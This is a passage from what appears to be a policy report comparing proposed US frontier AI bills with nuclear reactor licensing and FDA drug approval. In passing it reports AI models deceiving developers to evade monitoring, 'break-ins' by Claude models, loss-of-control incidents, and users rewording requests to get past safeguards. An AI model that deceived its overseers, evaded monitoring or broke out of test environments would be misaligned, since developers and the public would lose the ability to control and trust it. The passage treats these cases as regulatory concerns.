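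If the IVO finds the fixes inadequate, the Under Secretary can order another assessment, but no clause requires the company to follow the IVO's recommendations. The bill's fines, up to $1 million per violation per day, apply to a developer that hires no IVO, denies it access or fails to respond, but not to one that responds on time and changes too little. (The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license," but those words seem to concern the IVOs.) An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then issue an emergency order temporarily suspending or restricting the model. Otherwise, the bill relies mostly on bad publicity to get developers to make adequate fixes.

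IVOs have incentives to be both strict and lenient. An IVO loses its license if models it has verified turn out to fall below the standard, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. This gives it a good reason to report problems. But the developer chooses and pays the IVO, and no clause prevents the developer from replacing a strict one with a more lenient one. People harmed by a model could hardly ever sue its IVO, which would be liable only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The threat of losing the license would therefore have to be the main deterrent to lenient verification.

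Finally, the scheme would give developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident," such as stolen weights, loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The June draft had allowed 15 days. If anyone's life is in immediate danger, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers would also report on the catastrophic risks of models they use internally.

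The bill doesn't define loss of control, so it is unclear whether a developer would have to report break-ins like those by Anthropic's Claude models. Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

Employees could report incidents through the same confidential channel. The June draft would have protected them from retaliation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, points out that the bill dropped this protection.

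The requirements would take effect slowly. Large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. The largest would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one able to take a client. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days and the first license came on the same day, the hiring requirement would begin about eighteen months after enactment, and the first report might come six months later.

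### What would happen to state laws?

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can set minimum requirements and let states add stricter ones, or it can bar states from regulating a subject at all.

California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. New York and Illinois have their own versions. The FRONTIER Act closely resembles these state laws, apart from the IVOs, so companies would face overlapping federal and state duties unless Congress displaced one set.

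For three years, the June draft would have displaced all state laws specifically about developing AI models. The narrower July bill would displace state rules on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It would leave alone general laws, laws protecting minors, and rules on how people use AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets and includes no three-year limit.

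*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, defends this as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A developer releases the same model everywhere, so three incident deadlines and three kinds of audit would cost money without necessarily making the model safer. In return, the bill would let state attorneys general receive the incident reports and sue developers under the federal act.

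Preemption would do little harm if the federal rules were at least as strong as the state ones and someone enforced them. The July bill gives reason to doubt the enforcement, because the federal office would have no clear budget. Unless Congress delayed the preemption, states would also lose their own rules up to a year before the main federal duties began. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation counted preemption and the missing whistleblower provisions among the bill's problems in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

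### The November revisions and two stricter bills

By autumn, lawmakers were hearing demands for both stronger and weaker legislation. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The same day, Trahan and Virginia Democrat Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

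Anthropic was also circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now.

Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, 2026. It would create an Office of AI Security in Commerce, led by a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. This addresses the complaint that the July bill created a leadership post without an office beneath it. The government would assign evaluators to developers, so developers could no longer choose a lenient one. Stronger state laws would remain in force. Obernolte, who led the original bill with Trahan, has not joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

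On the same day, Beyer, California Democrat Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would include mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy also wanted to leave room for Utah's own safeguards, so support for protecting state laws isn't limited to Democrats.

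A full discussion draft followed about two weeks later. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The testing center could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. They call the draft the strongest of the current bills but object that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

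*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, also calls for resident evaluators, in the form of independent examiners inside AI companies. As a precedent outside AI, it notes that the Pentagon stations staff in contractors' factories to watch weapons being built. The proposal would pair the examiners with a government scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. This would give them a common standard to apply, which the FRONTIER Act's cost-benefit test doesn't provide.

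Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a license for each advanced model before releasing it, an idea that Romney and his colleagues dropped in 2024. IVOs would assess each model, as under the FRONTIER Act, but a developer could not release a model without a license and accept the bad publicity.

| Proposal | Host department | Developers covered | What is reviewed | Who reviews | Who can stop a model |
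|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley-Blumenthal, 2025) | Energy | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations | Models | Federal program | No one on test results alone; release is illegal without participation |
| H.R. 9363 (June 2026) | Commerce | Volunteers | Models that bear on national or economic security | Federal center | No one |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Commerce | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Safety frameworks and compliance | Licensed IVOs | No stop power in the sponsors' summary |
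| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Commerce | For IVO review, over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years; lighter duties for others | Safety frameworks, company practices and risk mitigation | IVOs that developers hire | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (November 2026) | Commerce | Frontier developers | Developers' handling of catastrophic risk | Evaluators that the government assigns | Commerce |
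| SAFE AI Act draft (December 2026) | Commerce | Frontier developers | Models, before internal or outside use | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Commerce | Developers of advanced models | Models, before release | IVOs | Commerce, by refusing a license |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | New Department of AI | Anyone building a banned system | Whether a system falls under the ban | The new department | Congress, through the ban itself |

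(A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to shut their most powerful systems down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026).)

### Where the bills stand

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill in the table that has not passed by then will lapse. H.R. 9363 has cleared a committee. Subramanyam sought a September committee vote on the original FRONTIER Act, but Trahan's revision has since superseded that text. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and its sponsors would have to introduce it before any committee could vote on it. In practice, supporters of all these designs will have to start again in January.

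Democrats will then control Congress, including its committee chairs and calendar. That improves the prospects of the three bills from Trahan, Jacobs, Beyer and Schiff, none of which would override stronger state laws, and probably worsens the prospects of preemption. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes, so a purely Democratic bill is unlikely to become law. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, and Maloy is so far its only Republican sponsor.

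Trump's position is hard to predict. He has favored voluntary measures, yet the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. Since his White House already expects outside audits, he might more readily accept a law that requires them than a law that makes companies wait for a license.

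## How does the United States license nuclear reactors?

Nobody may build or run a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The agency, led by five commissioners, examines the design, the site and the owner's plans before construction, and keeps inspectors at the plant once it is running. This is a strict form of premarket approval. Congress set up the NRC after losing confidence in the agency that previously regulated reactors.

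### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also ran the nuclear weapons program, to both encourage the new industry and regulate its safety.

The conflict soon appeared at Fermi 1, a new type of reactor planned about 30 miles from Detroit. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders et al., 2026) recounts that the AEC's chairman told Congress in 1956 that he had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking, although his agency hadn't finished its review. This gave the public good reason to doubt that the review could end in a refusal. The AEC then granted the construction permit, even though its expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. A cooling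 problem later melted two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies, but no radiation escaped.

In the late 1960s the AEC also fell behind. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while its caseload grew by about 600 percent, according to the NRC's short history of the period. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. (Longstreth and colleagues put it at 37 months by 1970.)

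The new reactors were much larger than any then in operation. If one lost its cooling water, the molten core might break through the containment building, so safety depended on an emergency system that would pump in more water. But the AEC was eager to promote breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use, and it diverted money from testing the emergency system to developing them. When researchers ran small-scale tests in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency water escaped without reaching the simulated core. That core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the result proved little about a real plant. The AEC still tried to keep the result quiet and even withheld it from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency.

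By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it, according to the NRC's *Our History*. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and the AEC's two successor agencies opened on January 19, 1975, as Wellock and Boyle (2025) record in *Atomic Fission*. One took over research and promotion and later became part of the Energy Department. The other, the NRC, inherited the AEC's licensing work, safety rules, advisory committee and regulatory staff.

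### The standard and the path to a license

Before it issues a license, the NRC must have "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. The law doesn't define adequate protection. It lets the agency set whatever standards it considers "necessary or desirable" to protect health and minimize danger, as the NRC's *Governing Legislation* explains. The NRC has therefore given the phrase its meaning through decades of detailed regulations on cooling, containment, training and many other areas.

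Adequate protection allows some risk, but it is not a cost-benefit test. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, although it may for improvements beyond that level. The FRONTIER Act's standard for AI is much more permissive, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Under the original procedure, a utility gets a construction permit, builds the plant and then applies for an operating license. This allows work to begin before engineers have settled every detail, but the owner can spend billions of dollars before learning whether the plant may run. The NRC later added a combined license, which authorizes both construction and operation, though the plant cannot start running until inspections confirm that the owner built what the license describes. By March 2022 the agency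 had finished reviewing eight combined license applications, covering 14 reactors.

A company can also ask the NRC to certify a standard design without tying it to a particular site. Utilities that choose the certified design don't have to argue its safety again. An AI equivalent would be to approve a base model once and let many companies build products on it.

People who live near a proposed plant can challenge the application in a contested hearing. The commission must hold a hearing on certain major applications even if nobody objects. The advisory committee gives an opinion separate from the staff's.

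### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, about half the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, without a major release of radiation. Regulators had worried most about a large pipe breaking, but this accident resulted from small equipment failures and operators' mistakes.

President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. It accused the NRC of concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety and found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" in key offices. It concluded that the agency lacked the organization and management to pursue safety effectively and needed restructuring. So the split four years earlier, which gave the agency a new name and a single mission, had not been enough to change how its staff worked.

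The NRC issued no operating licenses until February 1980. It tightened operator training, began collecting data on working plants and stationed two resident inspectors at each. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. Resident inspectors are a civilian precedent for the government evaluators the SAFE AI Act would place inside AI companies.

The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Its teams, which include engineers from other utilities, visit each plant and judge it against standards that often go beyond the NRC's. INPO gives the plant's owner a confidential report and a numerical grade. In 2007 INPO had a budget of $81.6 million and about 360 people, including staff on loan, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

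INPO can't fine anyone, but it has leverage through insurance. The utilities' mutual insurer reads its reports, and a utility that INPO suspended would have trouble getting coverage. In August 1979, an NRC official noted that the industry expected to make INPO membership a condition of a planned mutual insurance scheme (Mattson 1979). As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues that INPO is more effective than the NRC because federal liability law makes every plant owner help pay for a serious accident at any plant.

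The July version of the FRONTIER Act, under which AI developers would hire private verifiers, lacks that incentive. An AI developer could change verifiers and wouldn't have to pay for a competitor's catastrophe, whereas utilities can't replace INPO with a more lenient inspector and lose money if it misses a danger at another member's plant. INPO also works alongside a government regulator that can shut a plant down.

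### NuScale's review

NuScale Power's small modular reactor shows what the licensing process requires of a new technology. Gravity and heat, rather than pumps, move the water that cools the reactor's core.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2012 | NuScale tells the NRC where its design departs from existing rules |
| January 6, 2017 | The NRC receives the application |
| March 23, 2017 | The NRC accepts it for review |
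| August 28, 2020 | Staff issue the final safety evaluation |
| January 2023 | The NRC certifies the design |

NuScale's application ran to 12,000 pages, with more than 2 million pages of supporting documents, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design*. The company said in a statement on Business Wire that it spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labor developing the information for the application.

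The staff met their 42-month schedule, but the 42 months began only when they accepted the application, eleven weeks after it arrived, according to the NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design*. Certification took a further 29 months because the NRC certifies a design by writing a regulation. Like the NRC's schedule, the 90-day clock in the 2024 Senate bill would start when an application is accepted.

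The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) attributes much of the review work to an unfinished design. NuScale had not completed the required piping design when it applied, and tests of a new emergency cooling valve led to design changes during the review. The staff tracked 29 especially difficult issues. One was whether boron, which absorbs neutrons and restrains the chain reaction, could spread unevenly through the cooling water and let the reaction restart. NuScale answered about 70 percent of the staff's questions within its own 60-day target.

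The NRC also faulted itself for giving NuScale no estimate of the review's cost. It also said its reviewers worked in separate groups that didn't always know how much their part mattered to overall safety. NuScale wanted a formal way to appeal the staff's preliminary interpretations of the rules, because it thought each applicant faced a heavier burden than the last. The NRC declined, saying applicants could already take disputes to senior managers or the commissioners.

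Fortune (2023) reported that the design was the seventh to be certified in the United States. By then NuScale had already applied for approval of a larger version, which the NRC approved in May 2025, about 29 months after the filing and two months ahead of schedule. Not everyone thought the reviews were too strict. IEER (2023), a research institute critical of the project, said that serious safety concerns had persisted throughout.

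### Did the NRC make reactors safe or unaffordable?

Critics of the NRC point first to the drop in reactor approvals. Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorized 133 reactors that companies later completed, according to the White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025), and it has authorized only a fraction of that number since. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first unit took six years to go from construction permit to operating license, while the second took thirteen, from 1974 to 1987.

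Plant operators also complained that inspectors were arbitrary. A 1994 study by the consulting firm Towers Perrin found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and 41 percent of the plant employees it surveyed reported retribution for refusing. Utilities had commissioned the study, but the NRC's inspector general confirmed part of it the next year, finding that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to focus on the most important safety issues.

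The timing weakens the case that the NRC alone made reactors unaffordable. Licensing delays began under its predecessor, the AEC, construction costs were already rising fast in the 1970s, and orders for new reactors had slowed before Three Mile Island. A 1971 court decision requiring environmental reviews added about two years to pending cases. The NRC probably did raise costs, however, by changing its requirements while plants were under construction.

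The agency's direct charges are small by comparison. The NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) attributes most of an $800 million figure to the designer's own spending on development and testing. Some people had read an Energy Department presentation as saying that a final license for one advanced reactor would cost that much. According to NRC records, completed design certifications took between 108,000 and 257,104 staff hours, or about $31 million to $75 million at the 2022 rate of $290 an hour. But these figures leave out what a company spends to satisfy the reviewers. NuScale might not have written 2 million pages of documentation without the review, though it would have had to test its valves anyway.

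INPO reports that between the early 1980s and 2007, the typical plant went from six automatic emergency shutdowns a year to none, and from producing 63 percent of its maximum possible output to more than 91 percent. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates fell to about a seventh of their earlier levels. These are the industry's own figures, and they don't show how much of the improvement was due to the NRC, to INPO, or to the owners' wish to keep their plants earning money. But they are evidence against the idea that stricter oversight must make a plant less productive.

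In 1997 the General Accounting Office criticized the NRC for tolerating declining performance at some plants. Devanney objects to the standard itself, arguing in *TMI Lessons* that investigators were wrong to treat the Three Mile Island accident as intolerable when it caused no detectable radiation harm. But half the reactor's core melted, and a regulator that acted only on detectable harm would have ignored that.

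### The push for faster licensing

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to reflect the benefits of nuclear energy to society. The NRC still doesn't develop or sell reactors, but the change brings back some of the tension between promoting and regulating nuclear power that Congress tried to remove in 1974.

President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300 on May 23, 2025. The NRC must write into its rules a limit of 18 months for deciding on a new reactor and one year for deciding whether an existing one may keep running. The order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, starts the clock at "the first required step in the regulatory process," so the NRC should not be able to gain time by being slow to accept an application. If the NRC misses a deadline, a cap limits the hourly fees it can collect, but the application is not automatically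 approved.

The order also gave the NRC 18 months, until November 23, 2026, to revise all its regulations. More than 25 rulemakings were under way by July. That month the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, considered it perhaps the most consequential in a generation. On September 11 the NRC proposed another broad package covering licensing and oversight, which left it about ten weeks to consider comments and finish.

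On October 22, the agency completed its first major reactor rule under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The rule lets applicants use test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the Department of War has demonstrated, but they must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences between the demonstration and the commercial plant. An October 30 rule aimed to settle most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months. In November, the agency narrowed the advisory committee's reviews to new designs and significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

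Some of these changes address problems in the NuScale review, such as effort spent on minor risks. Cutting inspections is harder to defend, because the NRC would be relying on INPO, a private inspector that many new reactor companies haven't joined. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified the plan by citing the industry's strong safety culture and has called INPO's process "way more intrusive" than the NRC's, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). But only one of nine companies in an Energy Department program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers.

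### What does a frontier model share with a reactor?

Like reactor owners, frontier developers are few, and they train their models in data centers that the government can find as easily as a power plant. Inspectors could work at these companies full-time, and an agency could order a developer to switch off a model running on its own servers. The comparison with reactors fails once a developer publishes a model's weights, because other people can then copy the model and run it elsewhere.

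The physics of reactors is also well understood, so engineers can calculate how much heat a core will produce after shutdown and how much water is needed to remove it. No comparable theory lets AI developers predict everything a model will be able to do, or which rewording of a request will get past its safeguards. However, AI testers can run the actual model as often as they like, whereas the AEC's researchers had to use a tiny, electrically heated core to study a full-sized one. A bad test result is harmless if the test environment is secure, which it wasn't in the Claude break-ins.

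The biggest difference is in estimating how likely a disaster is. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which starts with something that could go wrong and traces the further failures needed for an accident. Suppose a leak occurs once in 1,000 years of operation, and two independent backup pumps each fail once in 100 attempts. Both pumps would then fail during a leak about once in 10 million years of operation (1,000 × 100 × 100).

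This calculation is accurate only if the pumps fail independently. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lit candle to check for air leaks and started a fire that damaged cables serving several safety systems at once. The same year, the NRC published a large study of reactor risks. It later withdrew its approval of the study's summary, which had presented reactor accidents as a smaller risk than fires and plane crashes, but the study had correctly pointed to the kind of risk behind the Three Mile Island accident.

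An AI developer can measure how often its safeguards fail on a set of test requests. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe from that rate, it would also need to know how many people will try to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how much the model would help them. Plant records show how often pumps fail, but there is no similar record of catastrophic attacks made possible by AI. Another difference is that attackers search for weaknesses, and one who finds a way around the safeguards can share it online. Every copy of the model may then be vulnerable at once, much as the candle fire damaged several systems together.

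The NRC's pace would also be a problem, because even its new 18-month limit is far too slow for frontier models. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and had Mythos 5 in use by June. Even if the office worked faster, the product could still change during the review, as NuScale's did. If a developer retrained a model or replaced its safeguards after submitting test results, the office would have to decide which tests the developer must repeat.

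## How does the FDA decide whether a drug may be sold?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company may sell it in the United States, and the company must first show in human trials that the drug is safe and works. Reactor licensing is also a form of premarket approval, but the NRC relies heavily on designs and calculations, while the FDA relies mainly on experimental results, as an AI office would. Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* notes that speakers in congressional hearings on AI have often named the FDA as a model for a new agency.

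### From honest labels to proof

The first federal drug law, passed in 1906, mostly regulated labels. It did not authorize the government to review a product before it went on sale, according to USP's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)*.

In 1937 the Massengill company of Tennessee sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid that would appeal to children. It dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison similar to antifreeze, without testing the mixture. The medicine killed 105 patients (Wax, 1995, *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*). Massengill had described the ingredients accurately. Its only offense was to call the product an "elixir", a word reserved for medicines that contain alcohol (The Scientist, *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*).

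The deaths led Congress to pass a reform bill that had been stalled for five years. From 1938, a company had to send the FDA an application showing that its drug was safe. The application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. The 2024 Senate bill resembles this notice-and-wait review, except that the 1938 law expressly banned selling the drug during the wait.

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave to pregnant women for nausea, exposed the weakness of the 60-day rule. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence thin. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the clock, and she had still not approved it when doctors abroad linked the drug to birth defects in late 1961. Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to *US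 Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The United States escaped most of the harm, although about 20,000 Americans had taken the drug in an unregulated trial.

An AI office could stall in the same way by delaying acceptance of a notice. Kelsey's case is a good reason to give reviewers extra time, but a public rule for extensions would be safer than relying on a stubborn reviewer.

In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using well-controlled studies whose subjects had given informed consent. Companies also had to report serious side effects after the drug went on sale. The FDA got 180 days to decide on an application, and a company could no longer sell a drug just because the agency had not responded.

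| Law or bill | What the company must do first | If the agency does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 act | Label the drug truthfully | The company may sell the drug |
| 1938 act | Submit an application showing that the drug is safe | The company may sell the drug after 60 days |
| 1962 amendments | Prove that the drug is safe and effective | The company may not sell the drug |
| 2024 Senate bill | Test the model and notify the office | The developer may release the model |

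Before 1962 a slow or understaffed FDA let drugs onto the market. Since then, it has kept them off.

### The path to approval today

Before the first human trial, a company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin 30 days later unless the agency puts it on hold. The FDA therefore still uses notice-and-wait when only a few dozen people will take the drug, but it must explicitly approve the drug before the company can sell it to millions.

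Human testing usually proceeds in three phases, each with a larger group of people than the last. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to perhaps 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and what side effects appear. Phase 3 trials typically enroll several hundred to a few thousand patients and compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.

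The company then applies for approval. The law requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which for decades the FDA usually took to mean two well-controlled trials. The drug can have serious side effects if its benefits outweigh them. The FDA can approve a cancer drug that makes patients very ill if it prolongs their lives, but it would reject a headache pill with the same side effects.

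For difficult cases, the FDA can convene an advisory committee of outside experts, who question the company and the agency's staff in public and usually vote. The FDA doesn't have to follow their advice. In 2020, a committee overwhelmingly rejected the evidence for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, but the FDA approved it the next year.

The agency did so through accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that should predict a real benefit. Aducanumab reduced protein deposits in the brain, but whether this slowed patients' decline was in dispute. The company normally has to confirm the benefit in a later trial, and the FDA can withdraw its approval if the trial fails. The manufacturer discontinued aducanumab in 2024, before completing the confirmatory trial.

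Approval comes with a label that specifies the conditions the drug treats, the doses and the warnings. The label limits what the company may claim in its advertising. Doctors may still prescribe the drug for other purposes, so the FDA controls the company selling a drug much more tightly than the doctors and patients who use it.

Even a large trial can miss rare side effects. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 74 percent chance of seeing no case at all (0.9999^3,000). If two million people later take the drug, about 200 will suffer liver failure. Companies must therefore keep reporting harms after approval, and the FDA can require new studies, strengthen the warnings or take the drug off the market.

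### Why a veto produces evidence

A company has reasons both to test its own product and to avoid testing it. A good result helps sales, but a bad one may end them, while a competitor that never ran the test can go on advertising. If the law allows sales with or without testing, skipping the test is often cheaper.

The FDA's veto changes this calculation because an untested drug earns nothing. A pivotal trial, the kind that approval depends on, costs between $30 million and $150 million, according to estimates cited in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). A company will readily spend $100 million on a trial for an even chance at a drug worth $1 billion, but it would be much less willing to do so if it could collect the $1 billion without the trial.

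The 1962 law tested this argument, because it also made the FDA re-examine drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Companies had been selling many of them for decades without the kind of trial that would have revealed this.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) identifies the production of information as one of the main lessons of the FDA, alongside product safety. The research group argues that the FDA has organized a whole field of expertise about drugs, while outsiders still know little about how companies develop and use AI. A veto would give AI developers a similar reason to investigate their models. They would have less reason to investigate questions the AI regulator doesn't ask, which under the 2024 Senate bill means anything beyond CBRN and cyber risks.

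### Has the FDA kept useful drugs from patients?

The 1962 law had a drawback. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, then compared the money the law kept buyers from wasting on ineffective drugs with the value of the good drugs that companies no longer developed because of it. He concluded that buyers lost far more than they saved and that the net effect resembled a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic account, adds that by his estimates the law doubled the cost of developing a drug and didn't reduce the share of new drugs that were ineffective.

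McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a critical comment on the paper in the same journal. According to a 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive, policymakers gave attempts to evaluate the law an "exceedingly chilly reception."

Comparing the years before and after 1962 can't separate the new law's effect from those of other changes. Thalidomide had frightened companies and doctors, and drugmakers may already have found the easiest treatments. Economists who later used the British industry as a control still found that the American rules had reduced innovation, so the law probably caused part of the drop, though not necessarily all.

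Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is weaker. He infers a drug's value largely from what buyers are willing to pay, which works well if doctors soon notice that a drug is useless. Often they can't, because many patients recover without treatment and others get worse despite a good one. The FDA's finding that nearly a third of the older products were ineffective suggests that the market had been slow to remove them.

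An AI office would face the same imbalance that Peltzman was trying to correct. When a regulator approves a dangerous product, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings, but when it delays a good one, the people who would have benefited usually never find out. The office should therefore expect more blame for wrongly allowing a model than for wrongly stopping one, which would give its reviewers reason to be too cautious.

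### Do deadlines make approvals less safe?

By the late 1980s patients and companies were complaining about slow reviews. Since 1992 drugmakers have paid the FDA user fees, and in return the agency has accepted target dates for its decisions. It promised to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

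In a 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a review deadline with drugs that it approved at other times. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for those approved just before the deadline. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight increase to a very large one. Because withdrawals are rare, a few misclassified drugs could change the result considerably.

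The FDA disputed the finding. In a follow-up, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that these approvals had more safety problems, including severe warnings. FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this second dataset contained clear errors and that the analysis ignored other obvious differences between the drugs that might explain the result. After they corrected the data and accounted for such differences, the link between pre-deadline approval and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

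Confounding is a serious worry here because reviewers finish easy cases early. A drug with ambiguous safety data is more likely to take until the last week before the deadline and more likely to cause safety problems later, even if nobody rushed the review.

More recent evidence from several countries gives Carpenter some support. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) studied informal deadlines such as the end of the year and national holidays. In a later summary, Cohen and colleagues reported that December accounted for 18.64 percent of approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, compared with the 8.3 percent expected if approvals were spread evenly. Drugs approved just before these informal deadlines had significantly more adverse effects, including deaths, and the pattern was strongest for the most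 rushed drugs. The drugs approved in December could still be the harder cases, but it is less obvious why harder cases would also cluster before national holidays.

The deadline in the 2024 Senate bill would put more pressure on reviewers than the FDA's target dates do. No law forces the FDA to decide by its target date, and a drug stays off the market if the agency is late. An AI office that missed its deadline would lose that chance to prohibit the model. If the office were unsure, it might rush to approve a risky model or prohibit a safe one to buy time for a re-review. Allowing a short extension, with written reasons, would make both errors less likely.

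### Faster approvals in 2025 and 2026

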